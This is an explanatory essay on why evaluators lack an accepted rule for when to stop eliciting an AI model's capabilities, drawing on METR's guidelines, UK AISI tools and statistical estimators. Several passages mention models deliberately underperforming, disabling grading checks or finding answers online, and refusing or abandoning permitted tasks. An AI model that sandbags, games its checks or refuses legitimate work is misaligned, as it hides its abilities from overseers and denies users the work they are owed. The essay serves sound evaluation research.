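# Why there is no accepted stopping criterion for capability elicitation

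## What elicitation is and what a stopping rule would have to show

Capability elicitation means finding out how much an AI model can do when it has good prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. Developers and government institutes do this largely to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a weapon or cause comparable harm. The same model may fail a task when given a one-line instruction but complete it when given a fuller instruction, a command line and more time, so evaluators have to decide how hard to try before they accept a low score. A stopping criterion would let them determine when they have done enough elicitation for a low score to count as evidence that the model lacks the ability, but no such criterion is generally accepted.

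To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. An evaluator tests one model with three methods, without changing the model between tests. Given a plain instruction, the model completes 12% of the tasks. With a better prompt and a command line, it completes 31%. With a program that lets it plan, keep notes and correct itself, it completes 44%.

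The evaluator can conclude that the model can do at least 44% of these tasks and that the first two methods missed much of what it could do. The results don't rule out that the model can reach the 50% threshold, since the best score is only six points below it and the last change of method added thirteen. The shrinking gains (nineteen points, then thirteen) don't establish a ceiling, because their size depends on the order in which the evaluator happened to try the methods.

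More tasks would not help much either. A score of 44% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points each way with 100 tasks, and about one point with 10,000. The larger test measures the model's performance with the third method more precisely, but it gives the evaluator no new information about how the model would do with a fourth.

### The usual methods

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten-member government network called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, in order to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. For example, a firm that wants a model for customer service needs to know how it will usually perform, while a safety test used to support a claim that a model cannot do something must measure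 close to the limit of the model's abilities.

The easiest method is to change the prompt, the instructions given to the model. A model that adds up a shopping receipt wrongly may get it right if instructed to work line by line. Tools let a model do things it does badly by itself. With a Python interpreter, for example, it can multiply two ten-digit numbers exactly. A scaffold is the program around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. When a model plans a holiday, the scaffold might store the bookings so far and show them to the model again before each new one.

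Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds only some of the time. Ten tries at a crossword clue, for example, give it ten chances to find a word that fits the grid. The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one attempt at a task (a token is a word or part of one). A model proofreading a long report needs a budget large enough to reach the last page. Fine-tuning is further training on examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred recipes with their metric conversions might learn to convert the next recipe without any instruction.

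Evaluators usually combine these. METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, tested several set-ups built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a simple web service, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. With a basic scaffold, the model completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's further training, and OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30% with the same kind of scaffold. METR then added more tools and a selection step, in which the model proposed eight possible actions and a second model, trained on human ratings, picked one. This raised the completion rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

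METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and thought better results were likely, so even the 5% was probably too low. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a more elaborate method is not always stronger. METR took its results as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act on its own. If that held generally, the problem would be milder. But METR had tried a limited set of techniques without full access to the model, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

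### Capability on a given date

A little notation makes the problem more exact. Let m be a model and e an elicitation method, with all its settings. S(m, e) is the score the model gets with that method, and E_t is the set of all methods known on date t. The model's capability on that date is then its best score over all those methods:

C_t(m) = the maximum of S(m, e) over all e in E_t

No score can exceed the maximum, so every test gives a lower bound on C_t(m). All three scores in the invented case are correct lower bounds, and 44% is the most informative. In practice, an evaluator tries only part of E_t, so even the best score from a long series of tests may be below C_t(m).

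This holds only for sound scores. A model can score too high if it finds the answers online or disables the checks that would have failed it. An evaluator can also inflate a score by trying fifty prompts on one set of questions and reporting the best result, which may be partly luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators tune their methods on 70–80% of the questions and report results on another 20–30% that they have not looked at during tuning. Such precautions guard against overestimates, but they can't show whether an untried method would have scored higher.

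Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model scoring below what it could reach. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score someone else could obtain from the same model. If the evaluator in the invented case had stopped after the first method, the gap would have been at least 32 points. The size of the gap after the third method is unknown and may be zero.

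C_t(m) can also rise without any change to the model. Suppose the three methods were the only ones known in March, and in June another team publishes a scaffold that brings the same model to 58%. Adding the scaffold to E_t raises the maximum from 44% to 58%. The March report correctly gave 44% as the best known score, but anyone who took it to mean that the model could not reach 50% was wrong. Since people rarely forget a published method, C_t(m) will generally stay level or rise.

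Changes of this kind can be large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt. That change is much larger than METR's eight points, which is a reason not to treat either figure as typical.

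Fine-tuning complicates the formula because training may bring out an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) attempts to define that difference mathematically. With enough training, a score reflects the training data as much as the original model, so someone has to decide how much training belongs in E_t. The distinction hardly matters if a thief has stolen the weights, since the thief ends up with a model that can do the task either way. An evaluator might reasonably include less training when the public can reach the model only through a monitored service.

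Published research often blurs S(m, e) and C_t(m). In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited studies of language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether that feature was on or off. The audit shows how often a reader cannot tell which method produced a score, but it did not re-test any models, so it cannot show how many of the conclusions would change on re-testing.

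### Why a low score does not end the search

An evaluator can stop once a model scores above the threshold, because one successful method is enough to show that the model has the ability. A score below the threshold shows only that the methods tried so far have not worked. But a developer wants to claim that the model lacks the ability, which means that no method a relevant person might use would succeed. Barnett and Thiergart write that there are "no principled methods" for telling whether evaluators have elicited a model's capabilities optimally.

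A low score is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if it was there. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model can pass the threshold at 50%, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test would find a real ability only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 41%. If it would find the ability 95% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 5%, even though the score could be the same in both cases. A stopping criterion is in effect a claim that the search was very likely to find the ability if it existed, and evaluators have no established way to work out that likelihood.

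Decisions about release and safeguards nonetheless rest on low scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes capability assessments as tests of whether a model has any of a set of prespecified capabilities, with further decisions depending on the findings. A developer is expected to add safeguards or hold the model back if it scores high, but can go ahead without them if it scores low. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumption behind this, which is that if evaluators could not get the model to do well on test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. The paper calls for developers to state this assumption openly and justify it. Developers also have an incentive to stop searching early, because doing so makes them more likely to get the low score that lets the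 release proceed.

Sometimes a low score even determines whether a model undergoes serious elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, under which the company runs in-depth tests with fine-tuning and tools if preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a hazardous ability. A model that does poorly on the preliminary tests may never be tested with the methods most likely to reveal what it can do.

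How much this matters depends on the danger. For misuse by people, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than those people could. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be achievable if evaluators can fine-tune the model and work without its safety training while the public cannot. For a model that might cause harm acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of the model's abilities, possibly while it deliberately underperformed. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify a claim that evaluators had done this.

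### What an accepted criterion would need

A usable criterion would first need a condition that someone else can check. "The team tried hard" is too vague to check. "The team tried at least three methods" is easy to check, but the evaluator in the invented case met that condition with a score of 44% and no idea what a fourth method would do. Any check also requires good records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Its advice on elicitation does not include a stopping point.

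The condition must also come with a reason to believe that it bounds what others can obtain. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes one. The developer replaces the people or models it does not trust with a "bounding adversary", a test team or test model at least as dangerous as whatever it stands in for. If this adversary fails, the real one should fail too. The argument weakens when better training or scaffolding methods appear after the test, because the real attacker may then have methods that the stand-in lacked. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) are more modest and have evaluators declare that another team is unlikely to improve significantly on their result.

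An elicitation method can be powerful without establishing an upper bound on a model's capabilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning was effective at recovering abilities they had deliberately hidden in models, but that it may be unreliable when good demonstrations of the task are unavailable. There may be no such demonstrations for some of the abilities that worry evaluators most.

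Finally, evaluators would have to agree on the condition. If one laboratory stops at 31% and another continues until it finds a method that gives 58%, the same model is below the threshold in one report and above it in the other. Evaluators are still far from agreeing. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The following month, UK AISI listed as an open question which measures evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are short, including in elicitation. The international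 guide of July 2026 left that question open.

A criterion that meets all these demands faces three obstacles. The set of elicitation methods is open-ended, so evaluators can neither list every method nor draw a representative sample. A search that looked thorough at the time of a test can prove inadequate when new methods appear later. Evaluators also have no common unit for comparing a week of work on prompts, a tenfold token budget and a fine-tuning run, so it is hard to say how much effort a test involved, let alone whether it was enough.

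## Rules that settle one method, and why they do not cover all methods

An evaluator who is testing only one elicitation method has good ways to decide when to stop. If the model, prompt, tools and token budget are all fixed, the score is an ordinary unknown quantity, and the evaluator can measure it more precisely by adding runs. Statisticians have long had rules for ending such measurements, and evaluators have begun to build them into their software. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning can extend to methods that nobody has tried.

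### Stopping when a score is precise enough

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, an open-source tool that estimates during a test whether more runs are worthwhile. Evaluators usually fix the number of tasks and repeats in advance. According to *Optimal stopping*, AISI's post introducing the tool, a fixed plan can use runs on results that are already clear and exhaust the budget before the harder cases are settled. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the statistics and the tests behind the tool.

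Suppose a model is due to attempt 200 tasks ten times each, for a total of 2,000 runs. For each task, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range in which the model's true success rate probably lies given the runs so far. The interval generally narrows with more attempts, and once it is narrow enough, the tool stops repeating that task.

The tool also calculates an interval for the whole group of tasks, typically one benchmark attempted by one model under one set of conditions. In doing so, it pulls each task's estimate towards the group average, more strongly for a task with two runs than for one with ten. When the group's interval is narrow enough, the tool stops testing that group and skips any remaining tasks.

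Under the precision rule, testing stops when the width of the interval falls below a threshold the user chooses. In his main tests, Pilditch used 97% intervals and a threshold of five percentage points, so when testing stopped, the interval extended about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate.

A stabilisation rule covers results that are too noisy to reach the threshold in a reasonable number of runs. The tool fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the line is nearly flat and shows no sign of steepening. Because the widths measure uncertainty about the score, a flat line means that more runs would barely sharpen the estimate. It does not show that the model's performance has plateaued, and the model might still score far higher with a better prompt. If neither rule applies, the group runs to its full planned budget.

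A string of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero, even if the model would succeed once in 200 attempts. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. With a five-point threshold, the actual interval must be narrower than one point. The tool also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

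Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering low, middling and high scores for each of three types of scoring. He let every test run to the end and recorded where the tool would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, and 81% on average. It would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 runs for GPT-4o, which scored about 50% on a set of hard science questions, and after 318 of 2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored about 5% on hard mathematics. On a 100-point scale, the scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

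None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard for low rates, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. However, the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. The early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so it is unclear whether the standard settings would have prevented the early stop.

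A narrow interval can also miss the true rate. In another of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. These problems are normal for a statistical tool, and more testing can probably reduce them.

The nine settings also illustrate a problem that more runs cannot fix. Six of them used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same writing benchmark, and Pilditch capped its answers at 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to produce different scores. The largest reduction in runs came with the 50-token cap, where the tool could stop after 54 of 2,000. The estimate was accurate for that cap, but the same model scored about 61 points higher on a 100-point scale with 5,000 tokens. An evaluator who had tried only the shortest cap would have been right to stop sampling, but would have had a very poor idea of how well the model could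 write.

Pilditch does not claim that a stopping rule for one method covers all methods. He writes that a stopping decision for a finely defined group supports a precise statement about "a specific configuration". AISI also warns that fixed-budget tests can underestimate newer models.

### What sixty failures show

Safety tests often produce no successes at all. If a model's true success rate with some method is p, the chance that it fails 60 independent runs in a row is (1 − p)^60. For a rate of 10% that chance is about 0.2%, so 60 failures nearly rule out a rate that high. For a rate of 1% it is about 55%, so 60 failures are just what one would expect. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

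(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The bound is approximately three divided by the number of runs. The evaluator needs 299 consecutive failures to lower it to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on who will use the model. At a success rate of 4.9%, someone who can try fifty times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also requires the runs to be independent. An evaluator learns less about a whole class of tasks from ten attempts at each of six tasks than from single attempts at sixty, because a model that cannot do one of the six will probably fail it all ten times. The bound applies only to the set-up that produced the failures, so an evaluator who adds a tool has to restart the count.

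Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate part of this. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does so for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. The possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The tree is far too large to search completely, but a program can add up the probabilities of the harmful answers it has found, and the total cannot be greater than the true probability of harm.

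The researchers compared the model's internal activity on examples of harmful and harmless answers, and directed the search toward branches that resembled the harmful ones. If this guide is poor, the program finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is weaker but still correct.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. Within a limit of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. At one setting of the model's randomness, the calculation showed that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 6 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling gave an upper bound of 4.9%. The upper bound is about 80,000 times the lower one, and the true probability could lie anywhere between them.

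Only the lower figure is guaranteed. It proves that a harmful answer is possible, which helps show that a model is unsafe. Showing that a model lacks an ability requires an upper bound, and for that Nazeri and colleagues still depend on sampling, with its usual margin of error. Both figures apply to one prompt, one model, one set of sampling settings, answers of up to 128 tokens and one definition of harm. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. A scaffold that lets a model run commands and react to the results would be even harder to analyze, since the tree would also have to include whatever the computer might return.

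### From a list of methods to all methods

Testing several methods is statistically straightforward. Suppose an evaluator has a list of 100 methods and wants to be 95% confident that none of them succeeds more than 5% of the time. For a single method, 59 failures in a row would be enough. With 100 methods, luck has 100 chances to mislead the evaluator, so each method needs a stricter test, and a standard correction raises the requirement to 149 failures in a row for each. That makes 14,900 runs, which is a lot for long tasks but possible. The evaluator would then have an upper bound on the success rate of the best method on the list.

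However, it is very hard to write a long enough list of methods. Ten optional sentences in a prompt can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways, and five optional tools allow 32 selections. With four scaffolds and three token budgets, the total is 393,216 methods, even if the evaluator never reorders or rewords a sentence. Anyone can also add another step to a scaffold, such as having a second model check the first one's work. Fine-tuning adds the choice of training examples, which may themselves come from another model with its own prompt and scaffold.

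A further complication, according to Barnett and Thiergart, is that models can learn from material in the prompt. If a model is partly competent at several of the skills a dangerous task requires, a user may be able to supply what is missing.

There are too many possible prompts to test them all, even though the number is finite because a model can accept only so many tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a scaffold can send a model any number of prompts in turn.

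Such counts exaggerate the difficulty, since nearly all of these methods are useless or almost identical. An evaluator needs only a good reason to think that the untried methods are no better than the best one so far. One possible reason is that fine-tuning makes most other methods unnecessary, which researchers have tested on models with a deliberately hidden ability. Another would be a statistical estimate of what the search has missed.

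### Estimating what the search has missed

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. If an ecologist catches 40 animals and six of the species appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is six divided by 40, or 15%. The reason is that any of the 40 animals could have been caught last, and it would have been a new species only if no other animal in the sample belonged to the same species, which is true of six. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that it grew out of his wartime work with Alan Turing on the German Enigma ciphers.

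Software testers have borrowed the idea. When they run a program on automatically generated inputs to find faults, they can count each new kind of behaviour as a species. *STADS* (2018) proposes using the estimated chance of discovering a new species to measure the risk that remains if testing stops.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turned this into a stopping rule for AI developers. Their procedure maintains an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and the developer stops testing when the bound falls below a chosen level. The developer can check the bound after every session without weakening the guarantee. They tested the procedure on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, in which a judge model had identified 538 kinds of failure. It needed 3,045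 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

This is a real stopping criterion, and an evaluator might try to apply it to elicitation. Suppose the evaluator tries 40 methods on one model and sorts the results by what the model managed to do, such as finding a software flaw but failing to exploit it. If six kinds of result appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next method will produce a new kind is 15%. The evaluator could stop once the estimate drops to 1%.

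The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each method is a random draw from a fixed pool. Li and colleagues need their sessions to be drawn independently from the tasks that users will bring, or from a source that differs from those tasks in a known way. They write that the problem "would be hopeless" if the chance of something new could change arbitrarily between draws, because one could learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones. Evaluators start with whatever worked on the last model, adjust it, and follow up anything promising, so their methods are not random draws.

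As a result, the estimate favors a narrow search. If forty small variations on one prompt give the same few kinds of result, and none appears only once, the estimated chance of something new is zero. An evaluator who spent forty attempts on different scaffolds and training data might see 15 kinds of result once each, for an estimate of 38%. A developer eager to release a model could therefore get a more reassuring number, with little effort, by running the weaker search.

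The estimate also depends on how the evaluator categorizes results. It is 100% if every slightly different transcript counts as a new kind of result, and zero if the only categories are pass and fail and the model always fails. For a developer who is fixing faults, Li and colleagues sensibly suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it, but elicitation has no obvious equivalent.

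The invention of new elicitation methods is a more basic difficulty. An evaluator working in March cannot sample a scaffold that another team will publish in June. The guarantee from Li and colleagues depends on a proof that the chance of a new failure never rises as testing continues, but an invention can raise the chance of a new result at any time.

Even with a fixed pool, the estimate would measure the wrong thing for a safety test, because it tracks how often something new turns up, while an attacker cares about how well the best method works. For ordinary use, frequency is a reasonable guide to harm, because a failure that users rarely trigger will rarely hurt anyone. But suppose one method in 10,000 takes a model over a dangerous threshold. Forty random trials would have about a 0.4% chance of including it, and it would add only 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next trial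 turns up something new. An attacker who finds it, or reads about it, can use it every time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) draws a similar distinction between average performance, which takes large samples to measure, and the upper limit of what a model can do.

The method works better when the draws come from one source. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows but has not yet stated in its answers, using a smoothed version of the method because the original is highly variable. This use is sensible because the answers come from the same model under the same procedure, but the estimate does not show what another procedure would bring out.

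### An attempt to bound the best prompt

The most direct attempt to estimate how much better an untried method could be covers only prompts. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) broke prompts into small fragments, such as an instruction to avoid filler words, and kept a fragment only if it repeatedly improved the model's performance. They collected fragments from the web, a language model's suggestions and the output of an earlier prompt-improvement program. A search procedure then combined the fragments, adding those that helped and removing those that proved unnecessary.

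To estimate how many useful fragments they had missed, the researchers used a relative of the Good–Turing method called capture–recapture. It compares the number of fragments found once (f₁) with the number found twice (f₂):

estimated number still unseen = f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

With six fragments found once and four found twice, the formula gives an estimate of three missing fragments. It tends to underestimate, so the answer is best read as "at least three". Spangher and colleagues then plotted how performance had improved as they added fragments and extended the curve to include the missing ones.

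The method beat existing programs for improving prompts by up to 14% on four of six benchmarks, with no significant difference on the other two. It also forecast performance well over short distances, with a typical error of about 0.02 when predicting eight fragments ahead. The researchers found that fragments rarely achieved much more together than separately. If that were true of elicitation in general, the huge number of combinations would matter less than it seems to.

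It is much weaker as an upper bound. Spangher and colleagues say that their estimates cover what their own sources have yet to produce, "not what no sampling process could ever find". They accept that an unseen fragment could have an unpredictably large effect, and their attempt to model the largest effects statistically failed. The curves they fitted also level off by design, so they partly assume that a ceiling exists. Their search leaves out tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning, and changes that do not split into fragments, such as a different tone or persona.

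*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), on how a developer might argue that a model is safe, requires evaluators either to get close to the ceiling of a model's abilities or to know how to extrapolate to it, for instance from the past rate of improvement in elicitation techniques. Unlike sampling, extrapolation takes future techniques into account. But the evaluator then has to forecast how much people will get out of a model with those techniques, and a few years of past improvements are weak evidence for an upper limit.

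## METR's written rule for ending elicitation, and what happened in practice

METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 focus on why a model fails, which the statistical methods described so far don't consider. A model that fails because its scaffold cut off half of the instructions will probably do better once someone repairs the scaffold, but that kind of repair won't help a model that misunderstands the chemistry involved. Evaluators who can tell such cases apart could fix the easy problems, make a serious attempt at the hard ones and then stop, and METR wrote down a condition for when they may stop.

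METR wants a score that represents what a model could do with a plausible amount of post-training enhancement, meaning any technique that improves a model after its main training run. It also wants to spare evaluators from doing all of that enhancement themselves. It requires active elicitation partly because a developer could adjust a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. That is harder to get away with when evaluators are working to raise the score.

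### The procedure

Evaluators need a development set of tasks to work on and a separate test set for the final score. They begin with basic elicitation, which means giving the model at least some fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting on its own, plus the best available scaffold. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and read their output, and manage tasks too long to take in at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators use whichever performs best.

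They then read what went wrong on the development set and sort the failures into three categories:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any set of tasks, such as correcting a bug or adding a little training data.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks.

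The evaluators work on the most important causes of failure, run the tasks again and sort what remains. METR has them repeat this until they have:

1. fixed or patched over all spurious failures, and
2. either addressed all major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types of failure emerge once these are fixed.

Patching over a failure means correcting it by hand in a particular run. A real failure counts as addressed after a good-faith attempt to train the model past it or build a scaffold that gets around it, even if the attempt doesn't succeed.

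The top-five option is a strange stopping rule. If each round of fixes exposes new types of failure, the model may be getting further into its tasks, and another round could well raise the score again. METR presumably allows evaluators to stop there because the work might otherwise never end.

On the test set, the evaluators identify every failure. If a failure is spurious, or belongs to a type they had already decided to patch over, they can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. All other failures count as failures. Counting a run as a success may overestimate the model, which might have failed later for some other reason, but overestimating is safer than underestimating in a test meant to rule out danger.

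A third party can then review the transcripts, the logs of what the model wrote and did. Each run counted as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer checks that the failure was real or a tradeoff, and that the evaluators had an acceptable reason to leave it unfixed. They may leave a failure if it never appeared on the development set, if they tried to fix it there but the fix failed or did not carry over to the test set, or if it remained after they worked on the five biggest sources of failure. Read literally, METR's rule requires only one of the two checks, but the rest of the procedure makes sense only if both apply.

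Evaluators don't have to try to fix a real failure or a tradeoff that first appears on the test set, so they can finish sooner if a narrow development set exposes fewer problems.

METR also warns that a low success rate on easy tasks may point to poor elicitation. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated attempts at one ten-point task suggest that something is wrong with the task or the set-up. If the total score drops significantly after evaluators remove or redo certain runs, METR treats that as evidence that they are gaming the evaluation.

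Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and so do not think another team is likely to beat their test-set result by much. They also declare that any safety margin they have added for future improvement is large enough.

A footnote weakens the first declaration. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. Evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach will predictably bring a large improvement. The declaration therefore covers only those methods in E_t whose benefit someone could have predicted. This makes METR's rule provisional, since it holds only relative to the methods known on a given date.

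### Eight failures worked through the rule

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at development tasks and fails 50 of them. The evaluators read the transcripts and find eight causes.

| Cause of failure | Failed runs | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions | 12 | Spurious |
| The model refuses on ethical grounds | 8 | Spurious |
| The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | 7 | Tradeoff |
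| The model submits its answer unchecked, with tokens to spare | 6 | Spurious |
| The model misunderstands a technical concept | 6 | Real |
| The model loses track of a detail from early in the task | 5 | Real |
| The model abandons an approach after one error | 4 | Tradeoff |
| The browsing tool cannot display certain websites | 2 | Tradeoff |

The evaluators have to address all the spurious failures, so they repair the scaffold, fine-tune the model to stop refusing and add a reminder to check answers. These fixes cover 26 of the 50 failed runs and three of the five biggest causes. The other two causes are the excessive checking and the misunderstood concept. Showing the model how many tokens it has left prevents most of the excessive checking. The evaluators also fine-tune the model on explanations of the concept, which doesn't help but is a good-faith attempt.

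The evaluators run the tasks again and find two new types of failure. The model sometimes overwrites its own earlier work and sometimes misjudges how long a step will take. Neither has an easy fix. They have therefore met the exit condition and may move on to the test set, although nobody has worked on the lost details, the abandoned approaches or the browsing tool, which together caused 11 of the original failures.

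A second team could follow the same rule and do more work. METR does not specify whether the top five causes include the spurious ones. If they don't, the team has to address all five remaining causes in the table. The ranking also depends on how finely the team divides the failures. If it treats the misunderstood concept and the lost details as a single cause, "reasoning errors", that cause accounts for 11 runs and moves up to second place, and the team has to work on both problems.

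The choice of category can matter even more. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure and giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff. The seventh failure in the table fits either description.

Suppose extra safeguards apply at a score of 50%, and the model completes 41 of 100 test runs. Seven more runs fail because of refusals or bugs, and the evaluators count them as successes, which brings the score to 48%. In another five, the model gives up early with most of its tokens unused. The score stays at 48% if the evaluators call this a tradeoff, but if they call it spurious and count those runs as successes, it rises to 53% and the safeguards apply. A reviewer who read the transcripts could reasonably accept either classification.

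According to METR, when a spurious failure comes from the model's habits, an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct it, GPT-4 should be able to learn to recognise it, and it should recur in the same direction. Refusals clearly meet these criteria. Giving up is harder to judge, because it may take an expert to know whether the abandoned approach would have worked.

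The largest judgement the rule leaves open is what counts as an obvious fix. Suppose that in March the evaluators know of no scaffold that stops the model from losing track of early details. They classify the failure as real, try unsuccessfully to fix it, and leave it. If another team publishes such a scaffold in June, the same failure in the same transcript has an obvious fix, and an evaluator applying the rule then would have to classify it differently.

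METR's definition allows for this by including "insufficiently sophisticated scaffolding and tooling" among the possible causes of real failures. A real failure is therefore one that the evaluators do not know how to fix. It may reflect a limit of the model or of the evaluators, and the rule does not distinguish between them. Teams also differ, even on the same date, in what is obvious to them, and a developer's staff may know tricks that outsiders don't.

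### An untested rule and a way to test it

When METR published the guidelines, it acknowledged that it had not carried out a full evaluation under them, and that no experiment had confirmed that the three types of failure are natural groups or respond to elicitation as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It planned to run the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 to see whether the score was reasonable, and suggested a further trial on a model trained to hide its ability until it sees a password.

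It also proposed checking the declarations afterwards. Another team would try to improve significantly on the result, and evaluators would later compare the performance they had projected with what agents achieved. These checks would be useful because a record of them could show how often a search that ended properly had missed something important, which is the number a stopping criterion most needs. A much higher score from the second team would show that the declaration was wrong, while a failed attempt would give it some support, though not much if both teams used the same methods.

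A useful record would take a long time to build. METR's list of its model evaluations has 14 entries from August 2024 to September 2026. Even if every one had come with a declaration, and a second team had tried and failed to overturn each declaration, up to 19% of such declarations could still be wrong, by the same formula that gave 4.9% for sixty failures in a row. The 14 reports also span several generations of models, so success with the early ones might not carry over to the latest.

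### The AI Security Institute's checklist

A team at UK AISI, the British government's institute, took a different approach. Over two months, it standardised how the institute's researchers run elicitation experiments and wrote a checklist of best practices. Researchers are to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They are also to report which methods failed as well as which worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. The checklist also covers finding and fixing "egregious failures", making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompt technique that could raise its performance.

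The instruction in UK AISI's checklist to fix egregious failures resembles METR's requirement to fix spurious ones. The instruction to exhaust prompt techniques is the closest the checklist comes to a stopping criterion, but the set of possible techniques is open-ended, so nobody can exhaust it. UK AISI's account of the checklist gives no test for when researchers have tried enough, and it has no counterpart to METR's top-five rule. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates. Its main aim was to make experiments reproducible and comparable, and a checklist can do that without a rule for when to stop.

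AISI has also produced some of the best evidence for reading transcripts. It analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often entered its refusal through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks that the model had never tried.

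Other faults were less visible. Three models tended to stop after an initial attempt and declare the task impossible, ask the user for help or summarise their progress. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning feature, even though AISI had set it to "high". An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate might have mistaken a refusal or a configuration problem for a lack of ability.

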